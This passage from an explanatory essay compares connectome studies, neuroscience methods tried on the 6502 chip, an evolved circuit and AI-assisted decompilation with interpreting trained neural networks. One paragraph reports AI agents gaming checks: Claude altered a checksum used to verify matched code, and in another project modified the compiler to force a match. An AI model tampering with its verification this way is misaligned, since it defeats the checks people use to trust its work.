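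Some researchers have made predictions from wiring without simulating a whole region. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) proposed from the connections alone that six types of neuron in the optic lobe help flies see shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that later recordings confirmed the prediction for three of them. A wiring diagram can also narrow a search. *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila* used one to look for places where the pathways for walking and stopping meet. It found no direct connections between the two sets of neurons, but both send signals to the same region, where they could act on shared targets. Experiments showed that some neurons stop the fly by suppressing the brain's commands to walk, while others act as a brake in the nerve cord.

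In these cases researchers used the connectome to narrow an enormous number of possible experiments to a few worth doing, then settled the matter by running them. Kyllmann and Keesey largely agree, and think connectomes are most powerful when combined with recordings and behavioural tests.

The mouse dataset combines wiring and recordings from one animal. Bae and colleagues recorded about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it watched videos, before slicing its brain. In 1979, Francis Crick used almost exactly this combination, for a cubic millimetre of brain, as his example of an impossible request. One early result is that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within and across visual areas. This is still far from explaining how a mouse recognises what it sees. Gao (2026), in *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience*, thinks that interpreting the large amount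 of descriptive data may now be the field's most critical problem.

### Which lessons carry over to artificial networks

People who study a trained artificial network start with almost everything that a connectome lacks.

| | Connectome | Trained artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Known, apart from errors in reconstruction | Known exactly |
| Strength of each connection | Estimated from the number of synapses | Known exactly |
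| Excitation or inhibition | Predicted, with errors | Known exactly |
| How a neuron turns input into activity | Not recorded | Specified in the code |
| Signals outside the wiring | Mostly missing | None |
| Changes through learning | One moment only | Developers can save the weights at any stage |
| Cost of an experiment | Engineered animals, microscopes and months of work | Changing some numbers and running the network again |

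The failures that come from missing data therefore don't carry over to artificial networks. An artificial network has no equivalent of RID's signals outside the wiring, and nobody has to guess which of its connections inhibit. Lappalainen and colleagues tested the value of this kind of information on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained a copy of each network on the same task, given only which neurons were connected, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. When they also used noisy estimates of the connection strengths, it rose above 0.9 at every density.

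The low figure for dense networks matters because many layers in artificial networks connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer. Researchers can infer a good deal about what the fly's neurons do from its sparse wiring, but a wiring diagram of a fully connected layer looks the same before and after training, because training changes only the weights.

A model can predict activity without explaining it, however, and the nerve-cord simulation better shows the difficulty that remains once the data are complete. Whatever its faults as a model of a fly, it is an artificial network in which the researchers could read and change every number. Even so, they needed many automated searches to find three neurons that could produce a rhythm, and 38% of the searches did not find those three. Silencing the inhibitory neuron in the full simulation didn't stop the rhythm, because other neurons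 compensated. Someone who tested the neuron only this way would have concluded that it played no part.

The small circuit also omitted the neurons that controlled the rhythm's speed. In the full simulation, as in living flies, stronger activation of DNg100 produced a faster rhythm, but in the three-neuron circuit it did not, because the search had kept only what was needed to produce a rhythm. Researchers who look for circuits in language models by removing components can run into both problems, even when they have every weight.

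In some respects, fly researchers have an easier task than researchers studying trained networks. Fly neurons come in types that recur from one animal to the next, so decades of earlier experiments apply to each new map. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged these types into just excitatory, inhibitory and mixed neurons, their predictions became no better than those from random settings. Trained networks have no comparable catalogue of neuron types. Fly researchers could also start from neurons whose function they knew, such as those that taste sugar and the one that lifts the proboscis. A language model has no known output neuron for deception that researchers could work backwards from.

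The optic-lobe networks are also relevant to training for behaviour. Networks with lower errors tended to resemble the fly more closely, with a correlation of 0.60, so performance gave some information about the mechanism. But the researchers still had to look inside a particular network to find out which mechanism it had learned.

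## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can't easily tell how much their methods miss, because nobody fully knows how any brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by trying the methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. They had its complete wiring diagram, could record every part of it and could run any experiment. In these respects, studying the chip is more like studying a trained neural network than studying a brain.

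### What the right answer looks like

A processor fetches instructions from memory one at a time, and a decoder turns each one into signals that switch other parts on or off. Registers hold the eight-bit numbers in use. To add two numbers, the processor sends them from the registers to a unit that contains an adder.

The eight-bit adder is a chain of one-bit adders. Each takes one bit from each number, plus a carry from its neighbour. Its sum output is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and its carry output is 1 if at least two are. Without an incoming carry, the sum is the XOR of the two bits, the function that the small networks learned. A one-bit adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors, which act as switches. Electrical engineering students learn to move between the levels of this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording used the hierarchy as their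 standard for a satisfying explanation.

The researchers used a simulation built by a team called Visual6502, which tracks all 3,510 of the chip's switching transistors and generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, though nobody played them. The simulation ran at 1,000 clock cycles a second, about a thousandth of the real chip's speed, so they recorded only the first ten seconds of each game as it started up.

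### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for connectomes. It sorted the transistors around three registers into types, based on what the transistors connect to and how far apart they are. One type stored the chip's state between clock ticks. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled when the registers used a shared set of data lines.

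These groups reflect what the transistors do, but the algorithm didn't label them. People could label them because they already knew what an inverter was. The chip also has only one physical type of transistor, so it would be wrong to treat the groups as different kinds of component, as a neuroscientist might treat groups of cells as different cell types.

Next came lesions. Neuroscientists often link a brain area to a behaviour by finding out what an animal can no longer do after damage to that area. Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip still got as far as drawing the game's first frame. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damage to any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves 385 whose loss stopped some games and not others. Of these, about 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only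 one. (The published counts add up to one transistor too many.)

None of the 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the game is a program on a cartridge and the transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs a certain kind of subtraction while starting up. A transistor involved in that subtraction will then appear specific to Donkey Kong, although hundreds of other games may rely on it and a different choice of three games would change the label.

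The larger groups are no easier to interpret. A game might need some of the 1,565 apparently harmless transistors only after the first frame, or might need them to be on, in which case forcing them on would do no damage. The 1,560 essential ones presumably include parts that add numbers, distribute the clock signal and fetch instructions, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. These were causal interventions, which Barez and colleagues require of mechanistic interpretability, but the results were still misleading.

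### Recordings that look like a brain's

The other methods only observed the chip. Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a spike, the brief pulse with which a neuron signals. They plotted how often each transistor spiked against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve and often use it to decide what a neuron represents. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows five of them, and none has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They probably appeared tuned because both brightness and transistor activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

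Correlations between transistors were also misleading. Among 64 transistors in the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the transistors did not act independently. When the researchers shuffled the data to make them independent, the number active at the same moment no longer matched the recording. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group effects in nerve cells, and often hope it will show how the cells interact. Since a chip with very simple interactions produces similar statistics, these statistics do little to narrow down the mechanism.

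Local field potentials are recordings of the average electrical activity in a small region of the brain. Jonas and Kording produced an equivalent for the 6502 microprocessor by averaging the switching of nearby transistors. The results looked much like brain recordings, with rhythms that differed between regions and signal strength that fell with frequency roughly as a power law. The rhythms were real, but they were by-products of the computation. Many neuroscientists see such a power law as a sign that a system has organised itself into a critical state, between order and disorder, but that is an implausible explanation for the 6502's activity.

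A Granger causality test then used those averages to check whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another beyond what that signal's own past allows. The test correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that receives the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder influences the chip's status bits. It also wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. A researcher without the circuit diagram could not have told the correct findings from the errors.

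Dimensionality reduction was the only method that combined the activity of all 3,510 transistors. It approximates each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared signals. Jonas and Kording used six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results. One followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These were real variables, but the researchers recognised them by comparing the six signals with 25 whose purpose they already knew. Nobody has such a list for a brain, and even for the chip, identifying the clock doesn't explain how it adds numbers.

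### Whether the test was fair

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some people told him they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports these reactions and objections from the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Evolution shaped brains over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Brains also vary in their responses, have spare circuits that compensate for damage, and change their connections whenever they learn.

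Most of these differences should make the chip easier to study, as Jonas and Kording argue. It is small and deterministic, and its wiring doesn't change. Spare circuits in particular make lesions harder to interpret, as they did in the simulated fly nerve cord. A method that fails on the chip could still work on a brain, but someone would have to explain why.

Sejnowski's point about software is harder to answer. A processor can run any program, but in the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". Donkey Kong isn't stored in the chip, so no lesion could have shown where it is. A trained network is more like the brain, because its weights contain what it has learned. A network could therefore have a neuron that serves only one behaviour, even though the chip has no transistor specific to Donkey Kong. The lesion study is still a good reason to test a supposedly specialised neuron on many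 more than three behaviours.

Another objection is that whole games are very crude tests, because each one uses many of the chip's functions at once. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) argues that carefully breaking down behaviour is as important as causal manipulation. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They expected lesions to be much more informative if the chip were repeating a single mathematical operation, and wrote that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They used games because experimenters can't yet make a brain perform one elementary operation at a time.

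Experimenters don't have to accept this restriction on a simulated chip. An eight-bit adder with an incoming carry has 2^17, or 131,072, possible inputs. Even at 1,000 clock cycles a second, the simulation could work through them all in less than half an hour. If a lesion spoiled only the third bit of the answer, that would suggest the damaged part computes that bit. The experiment is easy to run, but someone has to think of testing addition first.

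In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) returned to the 6502 to ask whether any measurement can distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one. They simulated the chip at the transistor, logic-gate and instruction levels. They set the registers to the same values at two of these levels, ran the same instruction and compared the results. To create a case where the explanation should fail, they fixed the accumulator's highest bit at 0, which lowers every value of 128 or more by 128.

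They ran similar tests on nine other systems, including a gas and a population of predators and prey. Of more than thirty measures, only some of those based on interventions reliably separated right explanations from wrong ones. They also built six small cases with errors that don't show in normal operation or appear only under particular interventions. The only measures that detected the errors in all six also disturbed the parts that were irrelevant according to the explanation.

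This partly supports the view that better interventions would have helped Jonas and Kording. In the 6502 tests, Méloux and colleagues compared the contents of registers and did not examine what individual transistors were for. People had also supplied the explanations in advance, and the measure can only check an existing explanation. Rare errors are also hard to catch. If an explanation is wrong in one case in a million, it takes about three million random trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

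### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks artificial networks would be a better testing ground than a chip. Neuroscientists tend to picture the brain as many simple units that add up weighted inputs, so a network is less likely than a chip to violate the assumptions behind their tools. Researchers also can't blame a failed analysis of a network on an unrecorded region or a missing chemical signal.

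Lindsay proposes a programme of tests and grades the possible outcomes. An analysis may produce nothing interpretable, or an intuition too vague to act on. A better analysis suggests a specific experiment, and the best outcome is that the experiment confirms the analysis. For example, an analysis of a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images might appear to separate activity reflecting the digit from activity reflecting the noise. If the separation is correct, removing the noise-related activity should improve recognition.

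Jonas and Kording chose the chip because they knew how it worked. Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing how a system works, because researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it and then credit the method. The dimensionality reduction on the chip shows how this could happen, since the researchers picked the number of signals that was easiest to interpret and had a list of known signals to compare them with. The method fell short even with that help, which makes their negative verdict more convincing. But without a known answer, a successful prediction may still come from a wrong explanation, so it seems sensible to test methods both on systems we understand and on systems we don't.

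Lindsay reviews studies of artificial networks in which how selectively a unit responded was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. This fits the chip's misleading tuning curves. Another study found that a popular way of comparing activity patterns in recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, depended partly on features unrelated to what the networks computed. Analyzing how the activity changed over time gave more consistent results. The Transmitter reports that Lindsay has since proposed merging the study of brains and AI systems into a single field, and thinks neuroscience would benefit most.

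### How engineers read the same chip

As Jonas and Kording describe it, the Visual6502 team removed the casing from physical chips with hot sulphuric acid, took 72 photographs through a microscope, and used software and human judgement to trace the layers of metal and silicon. This revealed the 3,510 switching transistors. The chip also has a second kind of transistor, which holds a wire at 1 unless something pulls it down to 0, but the photographs didn't capture the layer that identifies these. The team worked out where 1,018 of them had to be from the rest of the circuit and their knowledge of how engineers of the time built logic gates.

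Photographs yield only a wiring diagram, but people have since worked out what the parts do. Méloux and colleagues used a gate-level simulation that somebody had extracted from the chip by hand, including the decoder and the data paths. Specialist firms do similar work on modern chips, for instance to look for patent infringement.

Engineers succeed at this because they know what to expect. A processor that handles eight bits at a time should contain structures that repeat eight times. If each copy passes a signal to the next, the signal may be a carry and each copy a one-bit adder. They can check this with only eight trials, one for each combination of the three inputs. They also know from the published list of instructions what the chip must be able to do.

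The methods that Jonas and Kording tried couldn't use such knowledge. The two researchers concluded that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches. Their study therefore shows that standard methods can miss an orderly structure when nobody has a hypothesis about it. It is much weaker evidence that complicated systems can't be reverse engineered, since engineers have reverse engineered this microprocessor.

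But like Lazebnik's radio, the 6502 was an easy case, because other engineers had built it from parts that appear in textbooks.

### A circuit that nobody designed

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) describes a circuit he first presented in 1996. An evolutionary algorithm, rather than a person, produced it by repeatedly making random changes and keeping the better results. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits determined the behaviour and connections of 100 cells in one corner of the chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone.

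The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each onto the real chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 by recombining strings, favoring high scorers, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. By about generation 4,100, the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

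Many people had thought this impossible. The circuit had no clock to time the tones with, and its cells responded in less than 5 nanoseconds. Even the faster tone took 0.1 milliseconds per cycle, more than 20,000 times as long.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used a program that held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells. Some had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when they were held constant. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. In one corner, holding any single cell constant had an effect too small for the program to detect, but holding all of them constant did noticeable harm. Thompson had to settle these cases by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

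The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range present during its evolution, but became unreliable when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%, and it took 100 more generations of evolution to restore perfect performance.

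Thompson and a colleague later tried to work out how the circuit told the tones apart. Each tone is a series of pulses, which last 500 microseconds at 1 kilohertz and 50 microseconds at 10 kilohertz. They found that all activity in the circuit stopped soon after a pulse began, within 20 nanoseconds in most parts. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output reflected how long the pulse had lasted, so something must have tracked the time while the circuit appeared completely inactive. During that time, its power consumption was at the idle level, and a detector they built for very brief signals registered none. A computer simulation of the circuit could not distinguish the tones, and neither could a copy built from separate chips.

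They learned more by going back to the circuit's ancestors. The earliest one that responded to frequency began to oscillate after each pulse, at one of two speeds depending on the pulse's length. The final circuit has similar oscillations, and other cells use the first 100 nanoseconds of them to set a steady output. This explains how the circuit uses information about the pulse's length, but not what stores that information during the pulse. The early ancestor had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which could not tell the tones apart, so a logic diagram could not have explained the ancestor's response to frequency.

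### Which one a trained network resembles

Thompson explains that circuit designers have to divide circuits into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher and higher levels. Otherwise the physics would be too complicated to work with. Evolution needed no such restrictions because it selected circuits only by their results. The same is true of gradient descent, so a trained network's internal organisation is more like the evolved circuit's than the 6502's.

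The evolved circuit's sensitivity to temperature also resembles the XOR networks' disagreement on inputs outside their training. To make circuits less sensitive, Thompson proposed evolving them on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He warned that this might not work, because nobody could test every combination of conditions. Developers who train a language model on a wider range of situations cannot test every situation either.

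In other ways a network is like the designed chip. Unlike Thompson's evolved circuit, it has no signals outside its wiring. Recording its activity doesn't disturb it, whereas probing the evolved circuit sometimes stopped it from working. A copy of the weights behaves almost identically on another machine. The part of Thompson's circuit that was hard to explain lay below the level of the logic diagram, and a network has nothing comparable below its arithmetic.

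So a small trained network should be easier to understand than Thompson's 32 cells. The same doesn't follow for large networks. A language model has no list of instructions or textbook of standard components, so researchers have to discover most of its parts, whereas an engineer would recognise those of a 6502.

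## Recovering source code from compiled programs

A compiled program and a trained network are both long lists of numbers that nobody can read at a glance. Anyone with a copy of either can run it, stop it or change any part of it. Decompilation turns a compiled program back into readable source code that behaves the same way. Engineers have done this for decades, and AI models now do much of it.

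### What a compiler discards

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular processor. Suppose a library's software contains this function:

```c
/* Late fee in cents: 25 a day, at most 500 */
int late_fee(int days) {
    int fee = days * 25;
    return fee > 500 ? 500 : fee;
}
```

A compiler set to produce fast code can reduce this to six instructions. They multiply the input by 5, multiply the result by 5 again, load the number 500, compare the two, keep the smaller one and return it. The comment and the names are gone, so nothing in the instructions refers to libraries or fines. The choice of instructions only hints at the type "int", a whole number. The number 25 is also missing, because multiplying by 5 twice is faster than multiplying by 25 once.

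Some information can't be recovered from a function's own instructions. *ExeBench-FHD* (Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds a whole number and a fractional one. On many processors, a function receives the two kinds of number through separate sets of registers, so it compiles to the same instructions whichever number comes first, and even a perfect decompiler could only guess the order. In a complete program, the code that calls the function can show which order is correct. When Ashok and colleagues supplied missing context of this kind, the AI model GPT-6 Sol recovered more functions correctly. Researchers who study one component of a neural network in isolation may be discarding similar evidence.

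### How a decompiler works backwards

Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the usual stages. Disassembly turns the raw bytes into a list of instructions. The decompiler then translates these into an intermediate representation, a notation that doesn't depend on the processor. Data-flow analysis follows each value from where the program calculates it to where the program uses it, which is how a decompiler can tell that two multiplications by 5 amount to one by 25. Control-flow analysis traces the jumps between instructions to find the conditions and loops. Type inference uses the way the program handles a value to work out whether it is, for example, a whole number or a memory address. The result is pseudo-C, which for the library's function might look like this:

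```c
int func_401a20(int a1) {
    int v1 = a1 * 25;
    if (v1 > 500)
        v1 = 500;
    return v1;
}
```

A reader can now see what the function calculates, but not that the result is a fine in cents. The reader has to learn that from elsewhere in the program, such as an on-screen message that displays the number.

Even the first stage can go wrong, because instructions and data are both bytes. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes decompiling *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a Game Boy Advance game from 2001. The disassembler found 93 functions in the game, but the final count was 663. The program reaches about a fifth of those 663 only through tables of addresses, which a disassembler can mistake for instructions.

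Traditional decompilers are good at preserving what a program does, but their output is often hard to read. AI models produce more readable code, but it may not behave like the original program. *AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return 3, 5, 7 when given the number 3. An AI model's first version was readable and compiled without errors, but it returned 3, 7, 9. The mistake wasn't apparent from the style of the code. Running the code exposed it, and the model corrected it on the second attempt.

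### How often AI models get it right

Kohli and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these methods. They compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor, at five levels of optimisation (how much the compiler rearranges code to make it faster or smaller), with and without the names that a compiler can leave in the finished program. This produced 45,000 test cases. The table shows the average results for the five methods that start from a traditional decompiler's pseudo-C.

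| Method | Compiles and can be called | Behaves correctly in tests | Recompiles to the same bytes | Gain in readability over pseudo-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 22% | 0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 17% | 0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 19% | 0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile | 42% | 26% | 14% | 0.10 |
| DeGPT | 30% | 25% | 10% | 0.31 |

Agent4Decompile repeatedly compiles and runs its own output and uses the errors to revise it. Its code is the most reliable as a result, but is barely easier to read than the pseudo-C it started from. Methods that worked directly from the processor's instructions, without a traditional decompiler, got at most 7% of the functions right.

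Agent4Decompile's success rate fell from 64% on unoptimised code to 54% at the highest level of compiler optimisation. Removing the names lowered it only from 59% to 58%, so a method can evidently recover what a function does without the names that would tell a person what it is for.

The choice of language mattered most. In a smaller test, an AI model given one attempt recovered 47% of functions written in C, but only 1% to 13% of those in C++, Go, Rust, Fortran or Ada. Much of the C++ and Rust code compiled, but the test program couldn't call it because the model got the form of the inputs or outputs wrong. When Kohli and colleagues asked for C instead of the original language and let the model use the compiler's error messages, the success rate for Fortran programs rose from 11% to 29%. The tools and models work better on programs written in C than on those written in other languages,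 even though the instructions run on the same processor.

These figures probably understate what is possible. Kohli and colleagues ran the general-purpose methods on Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion weights, which is far from the strongest available. They also took their functions from the collection in which Ashok and colleagues found missing context, so missing context may have caused some of the failures.

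### The last quarter of a snowboarding game

The programmer Chris Lewis used a stricter standard, matching decompilation, for *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 racing game. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* explains that the recovered C must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original, with the same values in the same registers and the instructions in the same order. Hobbyists have recovered all of *Super Mario 64* this way.

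At first Lewis picked the functions himself and used AI agents when he got stuck. He then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, work through the functions unattended, starting with the easiest. According to *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, he made more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months, and he estimated that about 79% of the functions were feasible to decompile. The share of matched code rose quickly from around 25% to 58%.

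After that, as Lewis reports in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, no easy functions were left. He got to about 75% mainly by choosing functions that resembled ones already matched, so that Claude could use the finished ones as examples. Most successful matches took no more than 28 attempts, but one took 87. Progress levelled off in early January 2026 with 157 functions to go, and further work brought this down to 124. Claude gave up almost immediately on functions of over 1,000 instructions. It also struggled with graphics code and mathematical functions.

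One of the mathematical functions, only 86 instructions long, computes an inverse square root. Lewis knows this, but neither he nor Claude could match the function in months of trying. A programmer can write an inverse square root in a line of C, but it is hard to find the exact C code that a 1990s compiler would turn into those 86 instructions.

The opposite also happens. Lewis shows a short function that replaces any number below 4 with 4, then passes the result to another function. His C version matches the original perfectly, but it doesn't show why the minimum is 4.

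Lewis made most of his early matches with Claude Opus 4.5, and he thought the next generation of models might get further. Much stronger models have come out since, so the point where he stalled isn't a fixed limit. The later *Klonoa* project had matched 51% of the game's code when its author described it. The game's functions are unusually long, and the author expected the second half to include the harder ones.

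In both projects, the agents sometimes tampered with the test, so even an exact test needs to be protected from the agents it checks. When Claude couldn't match one of the *Snowboard Kids 2* functions, it changed the checksum that Lewis used to compare his version with the original game, and Lewis had to discard all the work done after that. In the *Klonoa* project, Claude got a function to match by modifying the compiler. The author thought this was justified for a while, until people with more decompilation experience dismissed the idea.

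The work also revealed features that players had missed. While documenting how *Snowboard Kids 2* handles cheat codes, Lewis found a code that nobody had known about. In *Klonoa*, Claude found a minigame that had gone unnoticed for 25 years. To reach it, a player must hold five buttons while the game starts, which opens a screen for deleting saved games, and then press Select while holding Up. Ordinary play would almost never trigger this. Safety researchers hope that reverse engineering will expose similar hidden behaviour in neural networks.

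### Which advantages carry over to a network

Lewis can be confident that a readable version of each function exists, because somebody wrote one. The closest thing a trained network has to source code is its training code and data, but these don't describe the network's mechanism, and a readable description of that mechanism might never have existed.

People decompiling a program also know what kinds of code to expect. C has a limited number of constructs, and compilers translate them in predictable ways. A game's release date narrows down which compiler its developers could have used. *Snowboard Kids 2* relies on a standard Nintendo graphics library, so Lewis could give Claude the library's documentation. Researchers know of only a few recurring parts in neural networks, such as attention heads that copy earlier text.

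Decompiling a program differs most from interpreting a neural network in how people can test a guess. If recovered C code compiles to the same bytes as the original program, the two programs behave identically on every input. People can check this by comparing the bytes, without running either program, so Rice's theorem is not an obstacle. For a network, researchers can usually compare a proposed explanation with the original only on the inputs they try. They can't compile the explanation and check for the same weights, because countless sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm.

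Researchers who build AI decompilers also have the advantage of plentiful training data, since anyone can compile a million C functions and train a model on the pairs of source and compiled code. Researchers trying to understand neural networks have little similar data, because almost no trained networks come with a correct description of how they work.

### Networks with a known source

One way to get such pairs is to start from the descriptions. RASP is a programming language designed to match what a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can do. A RASP program can select which positions in a sequence to look at, combine the information there, and apply a calculation to each position separately. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. The compiler is meant to give researchers networks whose workings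 are already known, so that they can test their interpretation methods on them. According to the paper, nobody will likely ever compile a full language model this way.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used this compiler to make a large set of networks paired with their programs, then trained another transformer to translate the weights back into programs. It reproduced the original program exactly for more than 30% of the test networks. More than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original (73% in an early version of the experiment). These are percentages of whole networks, not of the weights understood within each network.

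The experiment shows that a machine can learn to read weights if it has enough correct examples. But the compiler produces weights that are mostly zero and lack the superposition that makes trained networks hard to understand. The decompiler was also roughly a thousand times larger than the networks it read. At that ratio, reading a large language model would require a decompiler far larger than any existing model.

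### Decompiling networks that were trained

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers trained in the ordinary way. The method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a version of RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. This program is an exact translation if one of the network's standard operations can be replaced by a simpler one without changing the results. But its length grows exponentially with the number of layers, which makes it useless to a human reader.

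The second step removes every part of the program that makes little difference to the output, and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "is equal to" where possible. Huang and colleagues count the result as a success if it matches the network's answers on at least 90% of test inputs. One four-layer network had learned to find the most frequent letter in a string. Its exact translation had 16,201,616 lines, and the simplified version had three, which count the letters and output the one with the highest count.

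Other programs were almost as simple. A network that copies strings without repeated letters records, at each position, the preceding letter. To continue after the letter C, it finds the position whose preceding letter was C and outputs the letter there. A network that sorts numbers does so by repeatedly outputting the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. In both cases the researchers recovered an algorithm that works on strings of any length the network can handle, whereas a circuit usually applies only to a particular type of input.

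The method worked only on networks that had learned a general solution. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, they obtained networks that still worked on the longer inputs, and they could decompile a network for each. They could not decompile any of the networks that failed on longer inputs. They regard this failure as a discovery about transformers, since a network that relies on a jumble of rules of thumb has no short program to find.

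That explanation is plausible but doesn't cover every case. In another set of tasks, which involved recognising patterns in strings, networks for 14 tasks handled longer inputs, but the method succeeded on only nine of those tasks. A failed decompilation therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a general algorithm. The method is also less useful for safety because it works best on networks that already behave well on unfamiliar inputs, and people have more reason to inspect the others. And a program that agrees with the network on 90% of inputs could miss the kind of rare behaviour that Claude found in *Klonoa*.

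Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, though it might contain simple programs for particular tasks. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to decompile attention heads from real language models. They showed Claude examples of which words each head connected, and Claude wrote short Python programs to predict the connections from the text alone. The best programs' predictions overlapped with the actual patterns by 69% on average in GPT-2 and 79% in a Llama model with about 3 billion weights.

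They then replaced heads with programs, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. Many of the easiest heads to match look mainly at the first word of the text and contribute very little, so this small rise doesn't show that the programs explain a quarter of what the heads do. On question-answering tests, deleting heads from GPT-2 did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about half were gone. The programs also predict only where a head looks, not what information it passes on or what the rest of the network does with it.

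### Asking an AI model to read the weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could work out what small networks did from only their weights, printed as text. It could also repair networks and write new ones without training. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and found that Claude's ability to read networks depended heavily on the question. In all 15 attempts, Claude identified the attention head that copied earlier text. But when Kundu asked what language three small text models had been trained on, it answered "English" all 15 times. The correct answers were English, Japanese in Roman letters, and the programming language Python.

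Claude was much better at repairs. It edited a network that had never got a simulated car to the top of a hill, and after one round of edits the network succeeded in all 1,024 trials. Kundu found that the edited network followed a textbook solution to the problem, so Claude may have replaced the faulty strategy without working out what was wrong with it.

A larger repair shows more clearly that fixing a network is different from understanding it. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, tends to get stuck repeating itself when it solves maths problems. GPT-6 Astra traced this to a direction inside the network and removed that direction, which raised the model's score on a set of 500 problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude later raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% by changing only how the model turns its final activations into words. As with the edited facts in GPT-J, a successful repair is weak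 evidence about the cause.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) examined why such readings go wrong. One network sorted pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of vehicle and animal images. Given the weights, Claude correctly saw that the outputs fell into two groups and identified the dataset. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude still found the two groups but interpreted the classes as if they were in their usual order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. Claude had found the groups from the weights but had apparently supplied the class names from its memory of the dataset.

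AI decompilers may not transfer easily from software to neural networks, though most of Ahmed's tests were single runs. With software, Claude's familiarity with human code helps it guess what a programmer wrote, and compiling the code exposes wrong guesses. Ahmed also gave Claude a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy. Claude mistook it for an animal classifier and labelled one output "frog", based on a feature that responds most strongly to trees. Nothing in the weights contradicted the label. Ahmed knew it was wrong because he had trained the network himself.

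## One small network, built by hand and taken apart

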